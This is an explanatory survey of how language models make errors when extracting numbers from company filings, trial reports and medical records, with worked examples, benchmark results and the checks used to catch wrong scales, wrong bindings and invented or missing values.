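# Checking the factual correctness of numbers extracted by language models

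## What makes an extracted number correct

Data extraction means copying facts from documents written for people into named fields that software can sort, add up and compare. The documents may be company filings, invoices, clinical trial reports or medical records. Clerks, analysts and medical researchers have long done this by hand. Many organisations now use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, because it can handle unexpected layouts.

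A user lists the fields to extract, such as "revenue, 2025" or "patients in the treatment arm". Software converts the document to text and passes it to the model with the list. The model returns a record with one value per field, often in JSON, a plain-text format for named entries. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested ten small models on the filings of large US companies. Nandula asked each model for every figure's value, scale, page number and the exact line of text that contains it, or "not found" if the model could not find the figure.

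The record then goes into a database, a report or a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results from several studies). Most people who later use the number will never open the document, so a wrong value tends to stay uncorrected.

An extraction is correct when it is faithful to the document. If a company misprints its own revenue and the model copies the misprint, the extraction is still correct. Some checks happen to catch both extraction errors and errors in the document itself.

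### Two small examples

Two invented sources are simple enough to check by hand. The first is an income table from a company's annual report, under the heading "in thousands of dollars":

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 48,210 | 44,350 |
| Cost of sales | 30,140 | 28,060 |
| Gross profit | 18,070 | 16,290 |

The text below the table reports that revenue rose 8.7%. The figures are consistent because revenue minus cost of sales equals gross profit in both columns, and 48,210 is 8.7% more than 44,350.

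The second is a trial result. One arm of the trial (a group of patients who all receive the same treatment) had 23 events among 118 patients, or 19.5%, counting each patient once. The report also gives a second outcome, a symptom score, with n = 64, a standard deviation of 12.0 and a standard error of 1.5. The standard deviation describes how widely individual patients' scores spread around the mean. The standard error describes how precisely the trial has measured the mean, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of n (12.0 / √64 = 1.5).

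### Digits, sign, scale and binding

Suppose the field is "revenue, 2025" and the model returns 48,210 from a document that reports revenue in thousands of dollars. The digits are right, but if the database holds whole dollars, the entry should be 48,210,000. The model has left out the scale, the multiplier that applies to the printed figure. A stray minus sign would also make the value wrong.

An extracted number is correct if it has the right digits, sign and scale and refers to the right thing. What it refers to is its binding, which has five parts that must all be right: the entity (which company or trial arm), the concept (revenue or gross profit), the period, the unit (dollars, patients, per cent) and the scope (the whole group or one subsidiary, every patient in the arm or just those who finished treatment).

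The five parts come from Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, a benchmark for AI agents that answer questions from US company filings. One question asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. The model GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number does stand in a filing, and the model copied it perfectly, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The group as a whole held 2,854,645 shares. A number copied correctly and attached to the wrong entity, concept, period, unit or scope is a binding error. (Zhu and colleagues call it "right number, wrong account". Smink (2026), in *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, uses "scoping error" for much the same thing.)

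Whether to treat scale errors as a separate category is partly a matter of taste. Zhu and colleagues count a wrong scale as a wrong unit, and so as a binding error. Separating scale errors is useful in practice because they are recognisable, with the value off by a round factor, usually a thousand or a million.

A page may omit information needed to interpret a number. For example, large investment managers in the US report their shareholdings on Form 13F. Dollar values on that form are in thousands for filings made before 3 January 2023 and in single dollars for later ones, and a reader has to know this rule to interpret them. Nandula found a milder version of the problem in 30 of the test's 875 answerable questions, which relied on a page with no statement of units.

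If the document does not contain the figure, the correct entry is "not found", and a zero is an error. Nandula set aside 125 of 1,000 questions for this case.

### XBRL, or binding in machine-readable form

Many company reports already link each figure to what it measures. Companies tag the figures using XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a machine-readable format. Almost 220 reporting mandates and voluntary schemes in 65 countries use it, according to *how the xbrl standard works*, an introduction from XBRL International, the non-profit body that maintains the format. Companies pick their tags from dictionaries, called taxonomies, in which regulators and standard setters define concepts such as profit.

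XBRL International's *Open Information Model 1.0* (2021) defines a numeric fact as having a value, a stated precision and a concept, and usually an entity, a period and a unit. Revenue from the income table would become 48,210,000, precise to the nearest thousand, with the tags "revenue", the company's identifier, 1 January to 31 December 2025, and US dollars. A bank balance applies at a single moment, so its period has zero length. The model has no separate field for scope, but taxonomies can define extra dimensions that serve a similar purpose.

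Companies can embed these tags in the web page that people read, a variant called inline XBRL. XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Part 0* (2026) explains that the tag wraps only the printed digits. Separate attributes give the sign and the scale, which is a power of ten to multiply by. A bracket or dash that marks a negative number on the page has to stand outside the tag. Software that reads the tags can therefore get the value of "(1,496)" under a heading in millions without interpreting the layout. A language model that reads the visible text has to infer the value from the layout, as it does for any document without tags, which includes most trial reports.

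### How extracted numbers go wrong

Each part of the definition can fail by itself. The two examples supply a case of every kind:

| Error | Field | Correct value | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscopied digits | Revenue, 2025, in thousands | 48,210 | 48,120 |
| Wrong scale | Revenue, 2025, in dollars | 48,210,000 | 48,210 |
| Wrong sign | Change in revenue | +8.7% | −8.7% |
| Wrong column or period | Cost of sales, 2025, in thousands | 30,140 | 28,060 |
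| Wrong concept | Standard deviation of the score | 12.0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong entity or scope | Patients with a score | 64 | 118 |
| Invented value | Operating profit, 2025, in thousands | not found | 6,300 |
| Missed value | Gross profit, 2024, in thousands | 16,290 | not found |

Current models seldom miscopy digits, which is what most people picture as a copying error. Other copying errors are harder to spot.

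Smink describes a model that had to find a company's balance at the end of 2014 in a two-year table. It answered $1,701 million, but the correct figure was $1,171 million. The closing balance for 2013 was $1,701 million, which was also the opening balance for 2014, so the wrong number appeared in the table twice, once in the 2014 column.

A number for the wrong concept can be very close to the correct one. When asked for Exxon Mobil's current debt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the long-term debt due within one year, which was 4,892. The answer in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark was 4,955, a difference of 1.3% that is hard to notice by eye. Scale errors are much larger. In the same benchmark, the model took an amount of $542, printed in dollars, to be in thousands and reported "$0.54 million".

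A model can lose a number's sign between calculating it and reporting it. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for checking financial agents, describes an agent that calculated how lower interest rates would affect Citibank's pension expense. The agent computed −27 + 21 = −6 and then reported a $6 million increase.

Invented values often appear where the source gives no number. In Smink's study, a model had evidence that gave the Muslim share of Antwerp's population but not of Brussels's, and it supplied 2.5% for Brussels. The opposite failure is common in medical research. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the most frequent error was answering "not specified" for information that was in the paper. When the system entered something false, it had mostly taken it from another part of the same paper. For instance,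 it made a binding error in the period by reporting the sample size at the start of a study as the sample size at follow-up.

Researchers classify extraction errors in different ways. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on US filings by Yidong Jiang and colleagues, has separate labels for errors of unit and scale, time, entity and metric, which closely match the parts of the binding. Guan and colleagues use five broader categories and liken them to the assertions that auditors test, such as whether a transaction falls in the right accounting period. Medical studies tend to use coarser categories. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* sorts errors into missing, incorrect, fabricated and other, so a swapped column and a mistyped digit fall into the same category. Separating them would help anyone choosing checks, because searching the source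 for the number catches most mistyped digits but no swapped columns.

People make all of these errors too. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a review of extraction by people, lists wrong values, incomplete data, choosing the wrong outcome or time point, and misreadings such as mistaking a mean for a median.

### Why one per cent is a lot

An error rate of 1% per field sounds excellent. But records have many fields, and whoever uses the record needs most of them to be right at once. If each of n fields is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance that a record contains at least one error is

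1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each field has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a 50-field record contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395, or about 40%. At an error rate of 5% per field, it is 92%. For 95 out of 100 such records to be free of errors, the rate per field would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Independence is a strong assumption because errors often occur together in practice. For example, a model that overlooks the words "in thousands" gets every dollar figure in the table wrong. If every record were either all right or all wrong, an average error rate of 1% per field would mean that 1% of records are bad. If no record had more than one error, half of all records would have one. The 40% is therefore towards the high end of a range from 1% to 50%, and a user cannot tell from the rate per field alone where in that range a system falls. Guan and colleagues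 mention the same gap in investment memos written by language models, where few individual claims are false but a substantial share of the memos can contain one.

One error can change the result of a meta-analysis. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions* found a meta-analysis whose human authors had swapped the event counts of the two arms of one trial. The swap lowered the pooled risk ratio for hospital admissions with heart failure from 0.78 to 0.73, which made the treatment look better than it was. It also cut the usual measure of disagreement between the trials from 46% to zero.

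Confusing the standard deviation with the standard error in the trial example could cause a worse error. Suppose the standard error, 1.5, is entered as the standard deviation. Software that calculates the standard error from that field will get 1.5 / √64, or about 0.19, which is an eighth of the true figure. Many meta-analyses weight each result by one over the square of its standard error, so this result would get 64 times the weight it should.

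### Checking one value and scoring a system

There are six main checks for finding such errors. Source grounding links each value to its exact place in the document, so that software or a person can look there. Recomputation recalculates a figure from its inputs, such as 19.5% from 23 out of 118. Cross-field consistency checks test whether several extracted values can all be true together. For example, cost of sales and gross profit must add up to revenue. Dual extraction compares the results when two people, two models, or a person and a model extract the same field. A model judge is a language model that receives the value and the source and returns a verdict. In human review, a person checks the value against the document.

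A check can accept a wrong value (a false accept) or reject a correct one (a false reject). It can also abstain, giving no verdict because the evidence is too weak. Guan and colleagues designed their system to accept, reject or abstain.

In production, a check can use only the document and the model's output, because the correct values are not yet known. To score a system on a test set, people first establish the correct values, called reference answers, and then compute the share of extracted values that match them.

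Nandula's experiment checks a number's source separately from its correctness. An automatic checker first runs four tests: the answer must have the required format, cite a page the model received, quote text that appears word for word on that page, and give a value that appears in the quote. These tests would all work in production. The value is then compared with an answer key taken from the companies' own XBRL tags. One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months of 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line, which contains four figures, but returned −2,874 where the key had 3,145. The answer passed all four tests, so in production the value would have gone into the database.

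A test set can measure how many wrong values a production check accepts, but it cannot establish whether any single later value is correct. Even if a system scores 99%, the score doesn't identify which of the next hundred values is wrong. Zhu and colleagues note that their benchmark relies on reference answers to judge binding, while a check in live use would have to establish binding from XBRL facts and filing rules, without those answers. They have not tested such a check.

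Reference answers can also be wrong. A financial analyst checked 853 entries in an early version of the *NumTrace* answer key and found that 33 were wrong. The scoring software also had faults. Fixing them raised the share of Claude's claims that passed the binding check from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change to the model's answers. In one of the two reviews in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model was right and the human reviewer wrong in 14 fields, about 3% of the total.

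## Which errors occur in financial documents

Every check takes time or money, so it helps to know which errors current models make before choosing which checks to run. If models rarely miscopy digits, for instance, software that searches the source for each extracted number will seldom find anything wrong. Several research groups counted the errors models made with financial documents in 2025 and 2026. Their counts differ widely, partly because they tested different models and partly because they defined errors differently.

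### Correct numbers with the wrong binding

The most detailed count comes from *NumTrace*, the benchmark that supplied the Point72 example. Zhu and colleagues assembled 540 questions about 2,163 documents, nearly all of them filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Of the questions, 120 concern figures in financial statements, such as debt or earnings per share. Another 200 use proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders each year, and concern executives' deferred pay (pay they have earned but will receive later). The remaining 220 concern holdings on Form 13F.

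The three agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and followed the same steps. The model wrote up to six search queries, and software returned the five best-matching passages for each. The model then quoted the lines it needed, chose a scale and a formula for each figure, and wrote a short report with citations. It read plain text without XBRL tags.

Scoring software gave each number in the report three separate verdicts. The value check compares the digits with the cited source and, for a calculated number, tests the arithmetic. It ignores sign and scale, so a number a thousand times too large can pass. The binding check covers all five parts of the binding, and this is where a wrong scale counts as an error. The support check requires an authoritative source, such as a filing that no later version has replaced, that backs both the number and its binding. The results,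 as shares of the numbers that the software could score, were:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes value check | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Passes binding check | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Passes support check | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Passes value but fails binding | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |

Between 67.5% and 81.8% of the numbers that failed at least one check were binding errors that had passed the value check. Wrong concepts made up 64% of these errors, wrong periods 13%, and wrong entities or scopes 12%. For example, DeepSeek gave 7,832 as the part of Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year at the end of fiscal 2026. That figure came from a first-quarter report, and the correct one was 9,227. GPT and Claude made the same mistake about Exxon Mobil's current debt, so comparing their answers would not have exposed it.

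A scoring rule somewhat inflates the share of binding errors. When an agent's arithmetic was right but the result differed from the reference answer, the software recorded a wrong concept. One question asked for the three largest holdings of Jefferies Financial Group and how the value of each had changed. DeepSeek left out the largest, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and correctly calculated the change for Alphabet shares instead, so the answer was wrong but the number was hardly mislabelled. Without such cases, binding errors make up between 54% and 72% of the failing numbers and are still the largest group.

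A binding error can produce the right answer. In 37 cases, the wrongly bound number equaled the reference answer. One agent took a 50% limit from Apple's proxy statement for fiscal 2024 when the question was about fiscal 2022, and the limit was the same in both years. A test that compares only values would count this as correct, although the same mistake would give a wrong number if the limit differed between the years.

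### Group holdings

All three agents did worst on questions about groups of investment managers. Related managers sometimes report parts of a shared holding in separate filings. To find the group's total, an agent has to work out from a column of manager names which filings belong together and then add up the right rows. On these questions, 41.9% to 48.5% of the agents' numbers passed the binding check, compared with 87.8% to 100% on questions about a single manager's position on the same form.

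Group questions were 11% of the benchmark but produced 44% of all binding errors (172 of 394). In half of those 172 cases, the agent reported one manager's holding as the group's. The most extreme case is the Point72 answer of 256 shares instead of 2,854,645. For Prudential's holding of Broadcom, Claude reported the 23,240,649 shares held by one member, Jennison Associates, instead of the group's 28,526,203, an error nobody would notice from the size of the number.

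The exact rates are uncertain because the questions cover only nine usable groups. When Zhu and colleagues allowed for this, the plausible range for Claude's pass rate was 29% to 68%. The search step may also have caused some of the failures. In a separate test with standard queries, the search returned every passage needed for 57% of all questions, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest positions. An agent cannot add up figures from filings it hasn't seen, but it can decline to answer. Claude and GPT declined for about 17% to 18% of the requested fields and DeepSeek for 3.3%, which is one reason Zhu and colleagues do not rank the agents.

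### What a human reviewer found

A financial analyst with seven years of experience in equity research checked 360 of the agents' numbers against the filings. The overall pass rate for binding was 88.0% based on the analyst's labels, slightly below the software's 90.6%. Of the 152 numbers in the sample that failed, 131 (86%) had binding errors.

The review changes the results more for copying errors. The software had marked 31 of the sampled numbers as having the wrong value, but the analyst judged 26 of them correct. Extrapolating the analyst's labels to all scored numbers gives a value pass rate of 99.7%, so real errors in digits or arithmetic are even rarer than the table suggests. An error can also come from an outdated source rather than a misreading. One agent took a limit of 100% from an old version of a Coca-Cola pay plan, but the proxy statement for the year in question had 95%.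 The analyst saw labels from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced some of the judgements.

Faults in the scoring software were a much larger problem earlier. In a first sample of 224 failures by Claude, 172 were software mistakes. For example, the software misread periods written in ordinary words and treated a refusal to answer as a missing answer. Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of fault, and repairing them raised Claude's binding rate from 70.8% to 93.8%. In a new sample of 78 failures after the repairs, 2 were software mistakes. The repairs were based only on Claude's answers, so they may suit Claude's way of writing better than that of the other models.

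### Wrong sources and wrong formulas

A classification of whole answers gives a different-looking result. Guan and colleagues took all 190 wrong answers in the Snorkel Agent Finance Reasoning dataset, a collection of recorded runs by financial agents, and sorted them by the earliest cause of the error:

| Cause | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
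| Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Incompatible entity, unit, metric or basis | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity error | 2 | 1.1% |

These shares are rough. A single call to a language model assigned each label, and no person validated the results.

The category of bad evidence is also very broad. In one run, an agent was asked how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed. It opened a table of total income before tax instead of one for continuing operations, and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Under the *NumTrace* scheme, a number copied correctly from that table would be a binding error in the concept. Much of the 76% could therefore be binding errors of this kind, but the labels are too coarse to tell how much.

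Redoing the arithmetic does not catch errors caused by wrong formulas or mismatched inputs. For example, an agent judging the importance of Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. The arithmetic was right, but the agent should have divided by the revenue of all reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. It had retrieved both totals.

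Arithmetic errors look more common when models write at length. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies from official documents. They split the memos into 77,272 statements and checked each against the same documents. The documents contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the statements, depending on the agent. Wrong growth calculations accounted for 6% of the contradicted statements from the Codex agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, but 25% of those from the Qwen agent. In *NumTrace*, by contrast, software evaluated the formulas, so the models had little chance to make arithmetic errors.

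In 132 of its 402 contradicted statements, Codex wrongly claimed that a company had not disclosed a figure. In a memo on Home Depot, it described comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. The other three agents made this mistake twice in total.

Errors can also cluster in the same memos. Codex made an average of 63 statements per memo, with an error rate of 1.77%. If the errors were independent, about 68% of its memos would contain at least one (1 − 0.9823⁶³). The actual share was 37%, because Codex's errors tended to occur together, about three per affected memo. For the DeepSeek agent, the same formula gives 43% and the actual share was 40%, so its errors were close to independent.

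Human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they checked. The paper's audit of statements labelled correct still has blanks where the results belong, so the number of missed errors is unknown. Xiao-Yang Liu of Columbia University co-authored all three of these studies, so their agreement that binding and sourcing matter more than arithmetic is not fully independent.

### Missing rows and unusable records

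*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a question about one number cannot show whether a model would drop half of a long table. The study tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, including filings, invoices and tax forms. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software, and its own product came first on every measure. The reference answers for many of the documents also began as values that several extraction systems agreed on, so an error shared by all of those systems could have entered the answer key. The ranking therefore deserves little weight, but how the rival systems failed is worth following up.

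On long documents, the systems mostly dropped records and seldom misread them. Gemini 3.5 Flash, called once per document, returned correct values for 88% of the expected entries in documents of up to ten pages. In documents of more than 50 pages, this fell to 27%, although 84% of the values it returned were right. On tables with more than a thousand rows, all six models that worked in a single call scored below 10%. Agents that could write and run their own scripts did much better on those tables, with Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scoring 88% and Codex with GPT-5.5 scoring 79%. Only 20 of the documents were long, so these figures could easily shift.

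A model might stop after reading the revenue line of the income table. It would then return two correct values, 48,210 and 44,350, but omit cost of sales and gross profit. Any check of only the returned values would accept the incomplete record.

Systems sometimes return no usable record. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed to produce one for 43 of the 370 documents, nearly always because of limits on the size of the document, the output or the list of fields. Such failures can strongly affect a score. In an unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) gave six models 35 documents, including seven company filings with 369 fields each. None of the 42 attempts on the filings produced valid JSON.

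The score of zero out of 42 on filings provides almost no information about how accurately the models extract numbers. In 39 of the attempts, the model either returned nothing or left a stray comma that strict JSON software rejects but ordinary software could remove. Every field in an invalid record counted as wrong, so the six models together got 4.6% of all fields right. This rises to 28.0% without the filings and to 72.9% when only valid records are counted, though those records tended to be the easier ones. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are several releases old.

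### Wrong scales and invented values in small models

Smaller models that organisations can run on their own computers make some errors in large numbers. *LEDGER* (Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on 494 corporate annual reports. The models had between 14 and 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Each model received a whole report, typically around 100,000 tokens (word fragments), and had to find a single figure with its scale. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.05% of the reference value.

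Qwen3.6-27B found 91.4% of the figures, and two other models found more than 85%. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B found only 15.0% because it applied the wrong scale in thousands of questions, an error like entering 48,210 for revenue of $48,210,000.

The researchers then had the models extract up to 31 figures from each report in one pass, which changed the ranking. Nemotron rose to 65.5%, which Moslonka and colleagues attribute to the stricter output format. Ministral-3-14B fell from 87.9% to 41.4% and filled many fields with invented values. Qwen3.6-27B still ranked first at 77.2%. A model that handles single questions well can therefore fail badly on a full record, and changing the request can remove an error that seemed inherent to the model.

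### Errors from scans and page images

The agents in *NumTrace* worked from clean text, but many real documents arrive as images, which a system has to convert to text before or during extraction. Optical character recognition (OCR) software can do this, and so can general models that accept images. Digit errors are more common with images than with clean text.

*FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 systems on images of 859 pages from filings, contracts and tax forms, on which experts had marked 9,481 facts. A system had to reproduce each fact exactly and in its proper context, so turning "(1,200)" into "1,200" was an error because the parentheses mark a negative number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced 98.6% of the numbers correctly, GPT-5 66.8%, and Gemma-3n-E4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, 52.7%. These scores count both misread and omitted numbers as errors.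 Another language model did the scoring, after adjustments that brought it to 95% agreement with human experts on a small sample.

One of the OCR programs, MinerU2.5, preserved 98.8% of numbers but only 54.1% of monetary units, a category that includes currency signs and words such as "thousand". In the income table, a program with this weakness could read 48,210 correctly but omit the heading "in thousands of dollars". The scale would then be missing before a language model received the text, and a better extraction model could not recover it from that text alone.

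A system that gets most facts right can still make errors on many pages. Financial experts reviewed 306 transcribed pages from six of the systems. The best of the six, Llama 4 Maverick, got at least one marked fact wrong on 15.7% of pages, compared with 58.0% for GPT-5. Pages that mixed running text with tables were the most difficult.

Numbers in tables can be copied correctly but put in the wrong place. Moslonka and colleagues had 15 people inspect about 1,150 tables that the program DeepSeek-OCR-2 had converted from annual reports. The inspectors judged the numbers almost perfect, but found the contents correctly aligned in only 81.5% of the tables. A shifted column would put 28,060 where 30,140 belongs, with every digit intact. In a study by He and colleagues, the same program scored much lower on numbers, at 82.6%. These researchers chose visually complex pages and also required the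 numbers to have the right context. That may explain the gap, but neither study shows that it does.

Strong models can also make errors on poor images. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 93.6% overall but 81.0% on rotated pages and pages that existed only as images. On a degraded list of parties to a bankruptcy, it ran words together and garbled e-mail addresses, and it can presumably garble amounts as well.

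### Strong models, small models and the choice of test

For the strongest models reading clean text, the main risks are numbers attached to the wrong label and, in long tables, missing rows. Searching the source for the extracted digits detects neither error. Small models make these errors too, but some also get the scale wrong throughout or fill empty fields with invented values, and weak image readers also misread digits. These additional errors occur in bulk, so a small trial reveals them quickly.

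A model's size does not reliably predict which group it belongs in. In the test by He and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL preserved 98.5% of the numbers on page images, while the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 preserved 87.7%. The instructions, the output format and the image-reading step can matter as much as the model.

Which error appears most common also depends heavily on the test. Nemotron's 15.0% in *LEDGER* results from scale errors. If its answers were off by factors of a thousand or a million, the value check in *NumTrace* would accept them and the binding check would reject them, so the same model would appear to copy values very well but bind them poorly.

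The choice of documents affects the error rate even more. Zhu and colleagues deliberately favoured investment managers whose filings contain known traps, such as group holdings and changed units. Claude made binding errors in 18.2% of its scored numbers from Form 13F, but only 1.8% of those from financial statements. Without the Form 13F questions, the binding error rate is 1.3% for Claude, 0.4% for GPT and 5.9% for DeepSeek.

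## Which errors occur in trial reports and medical records

Language models perform two different extraction tasks in medicine. Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, need results from published papers, such as the number of deaths in each trial arm. Hospitals and disease registries need values from patients' records, such as laboratory results or tumour size.

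A trial paper may report the same outcome for several arms, time points and patient groups, so binding errors are as easy to make as they are with company filings. A radiology report, by contrast, is short and has few similar numbers, but it may not contain the requested value.

### Accuracy on published trials

In 2023, Liu, Lai and colleagues tested Claude 2 on ten trials, using a form with 58 items (*AI-driven evidence synthesis*, 2025). The model got 94.77% of 1,873 entries right and took about a minute and a half per trial.

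Accuracy on individual items often differed widely from that average. Claude 2 gave the correct number of patients with an event in all 57 results, for both the treatment and the control group, but the correct number of people excluded before the trial began in only 2 of 22 cases. Participant numbers like this one accounted for 79 of the 98 errors. In most of the failures, the paper did not print the number, so the model would have had to infer it from other figures. About 74% of all entries came from the two parts of the form that describe outcomes and results, where the model did well, so those parts largely determined the average.

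Later studies with more demanding fields found much lower accuracy. Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, built a system that works without human help once it has the paper. They developed it on 290 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, with reference answers from a published review. GPT-4o wrote a description of each field, based on the review's protocol and its manual for human extractors. It then revised the descriptions after comparing its answers with the human ones for a few trials, and extracted all fields from new trials in a single request.

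GPT-4o reached an accuracy of about 72% on the development trials. Each of the ten test rounds could include only five trials because of the model's input limit, so this figure rests on at most 50 of the 290. Kataoka and colleagues then ran the system on five trials from an updated search for the same review, and repeated that test with o3, a reasoning model from April 2025:

| | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
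| All fields | 61.6% | 75.3% |
| Numeric fields | 60.4% | 74.2% |
| Text fields | 68.8% | 81.7% |

Both models did better on text than on numbers, but the scoring probably explains part of the gap. A number had to match the reference answer exactly, whereas two reviewers accepted any text with the same meaning.

Most of o3's errors were wrong numbers. It returned a value for 92.9% of the numeric fields that had one in the reference data, but only 73.0% of these fields received the correct value. About one field in five therefore contained a wrong number, and about one in fourteen was empty.

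Two other studies found the opposite pattern, with far more missing values than wrong ones. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* compared three models from the first half of 2024 on 36 studies, which the authors of a Japanese sepsis guideline had used to answer five clinical questions. Each model went through the studies three times. Every session covered 504 background items, such as study design and patients' characteristics, and 208 outcome values, such as deaths. The averages over the three sessions were:

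| | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background items without error | 81.6% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Outcome values without error | 64.4% | 80.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing values, as a share of outcome errors | 83.4% | 73.3% | 92.6% |

The scoring again favoured text, because a background item counted as free of error if roughly 80% of its information was right, while an outcome value had to be completely right. Gemini's 27.8% is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 52%. When the researchers added an instruction to review and improve the first answer, Gemini's rate rose to 63.0%, so it was able to extract many of the values it had first left out.

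The wording of the prompt had a similar effect in *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026), which tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 on 58 trials of treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and bone disease. The models extracted between 21% and 76% of the statistical results, depending on the model and the prompt. Compared with a general prompt, prompts that listed the outcomes each review needed raised the share of information extracted by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Of all the errors, in text as well as numbers, 87.8% were missing values, 10.3% were wrong values and 0.7% were wrong units.

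Kataoka's system had a detailed description of every field, which may be why it left so few empty. If so, better instructions can replace some omissions with correct values and others with wrong ones, so tests of a revised prompt should count both.

The software around the model matters at least as much as the prompt. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five systems on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and asked each for 195 trial results. A complete result gave, for each group, the number of patients and either the number of events or, for a measurement such as blood pressure, the mean and standard deviation.

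| System | Share of the 195 results found | Share of returned results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| Codex | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| OpenHands | 71.8% | 78.2% |
| meta-pipe | 40.5% | 76.7% |
| Manalyzer | 32.3% | 98.4% |

MetaRigor, the researchers' own system, leads Codex, a general-purpose agent, by a small margin. Nearly everything Manalyzer returned was correct, but it missed two thirds of the results. If only the returned values had been checked, Manalyzer would have looked like the best of the five systems.

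### Wrong time point, arm or group of patients

One of the errors that Xie and colleagues traced came from SELECT2, a trial of patients with large strokes. It compared drug treatment alone with drug treatment plus thrombectomy, the removal of the blood clot through a catheter. The review needed deaths within 90 days, but the OpenHands agent supplied deaths in hospital:

| | Thrombectomy | Drug treatment alone |
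|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 90 days (correct) | 68 of 177 | 71 of 171 |
| Deaths in hospital (extracted) | 42 of 178 | 44 of 174 |

All of these numbers are in the paper, and in both rows the risk of death with thrombectomy is about 0.93 times the risk without it, so a reader of the final result would see nothing odd. But the death rate in the thrombectomy arm falls from 38% to 24%, and the smaller number of deaths makes the estimate less precise. With the usual weighting, a meta-analysis would give this trial about half the weight it should have.

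Mix-ups between arms or subgroups can be just as hard to spot. Li and colleagues describe a model that reported 32 patients in a control group of 17. In another case, the model was supposed to extract the percentage of male patients in the intervention group, which was 5%, but it gave the figure for the whole trial, 10%.

A subtler version of this error is to confuse analyses that include different patients. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all patients in the arm to which the trial assigned them, even if they stopped treatment. A per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the treatment plan. Suppose 104 of the 118 patients in the example trial completed treatment, and 21 of those 104 had an event. The per-protocol rate would be 20.2%, compared with 19.5% for all patients. Both rates are plausible and could appear in the paper, possibly in tables with nearly identical headings.

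Lin and Yeh (2026) list this confusion among the known weaknesses of their system, meta-pipe, along with reading from the wrong table and picking the wrong outcome as the trial's main one. They give no error rates because their paper describes the system without testing it. When Xie and colleagues tested meta-pipe, it reported 58 patients with severe disability or death in the treatment arm of another stroke trial, where the correct number was 36. The wrong count then went into the statistical analysis and the finished manuscript.

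A model can also choose the right table, arm and time point but the wrong statistic. Papers often print a mean followed by "±" and a second number, which may be the standard deviation or the standard error. The explanation of which it is may appear only in a footnote or the methods section. The studies above do not count this error separately, so its frequency is unknown, but it can have a very large effect on a meta-analysis.

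Models have particular difficulty getting several parts of a result right at once. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested two models on papers from five fields, including health science and civil engineering. Most of the results were correlations and similar statistics, so the task differs from extracting trial results. The models did moderately well at finding single items, such as the sample size, but almost never produced a fully correct record of which two variables a paper had compared, by what method and with what result. Typical errors were swapping the cause and the outcome, attaching a number to a neighbouring analysis, and merging several results from a dense passage into one.

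### Plots and values that the paper does not report

Some trials show a result only in a plot, such as a curve of patient survival over time. A person or program then has to read the number off the curve, and even a careful reading gives only an estimate. Lin and Yeh warn that their system cannot reliably read figures, supplementary files or complex tables that run over several pages. Software can also introduce errors into ordinary text when it converts a PDF. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review by Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), cites an accuracy of 68.8% for GPT-4 with automatic conversion and 100% when people selected the relevant text by hand.

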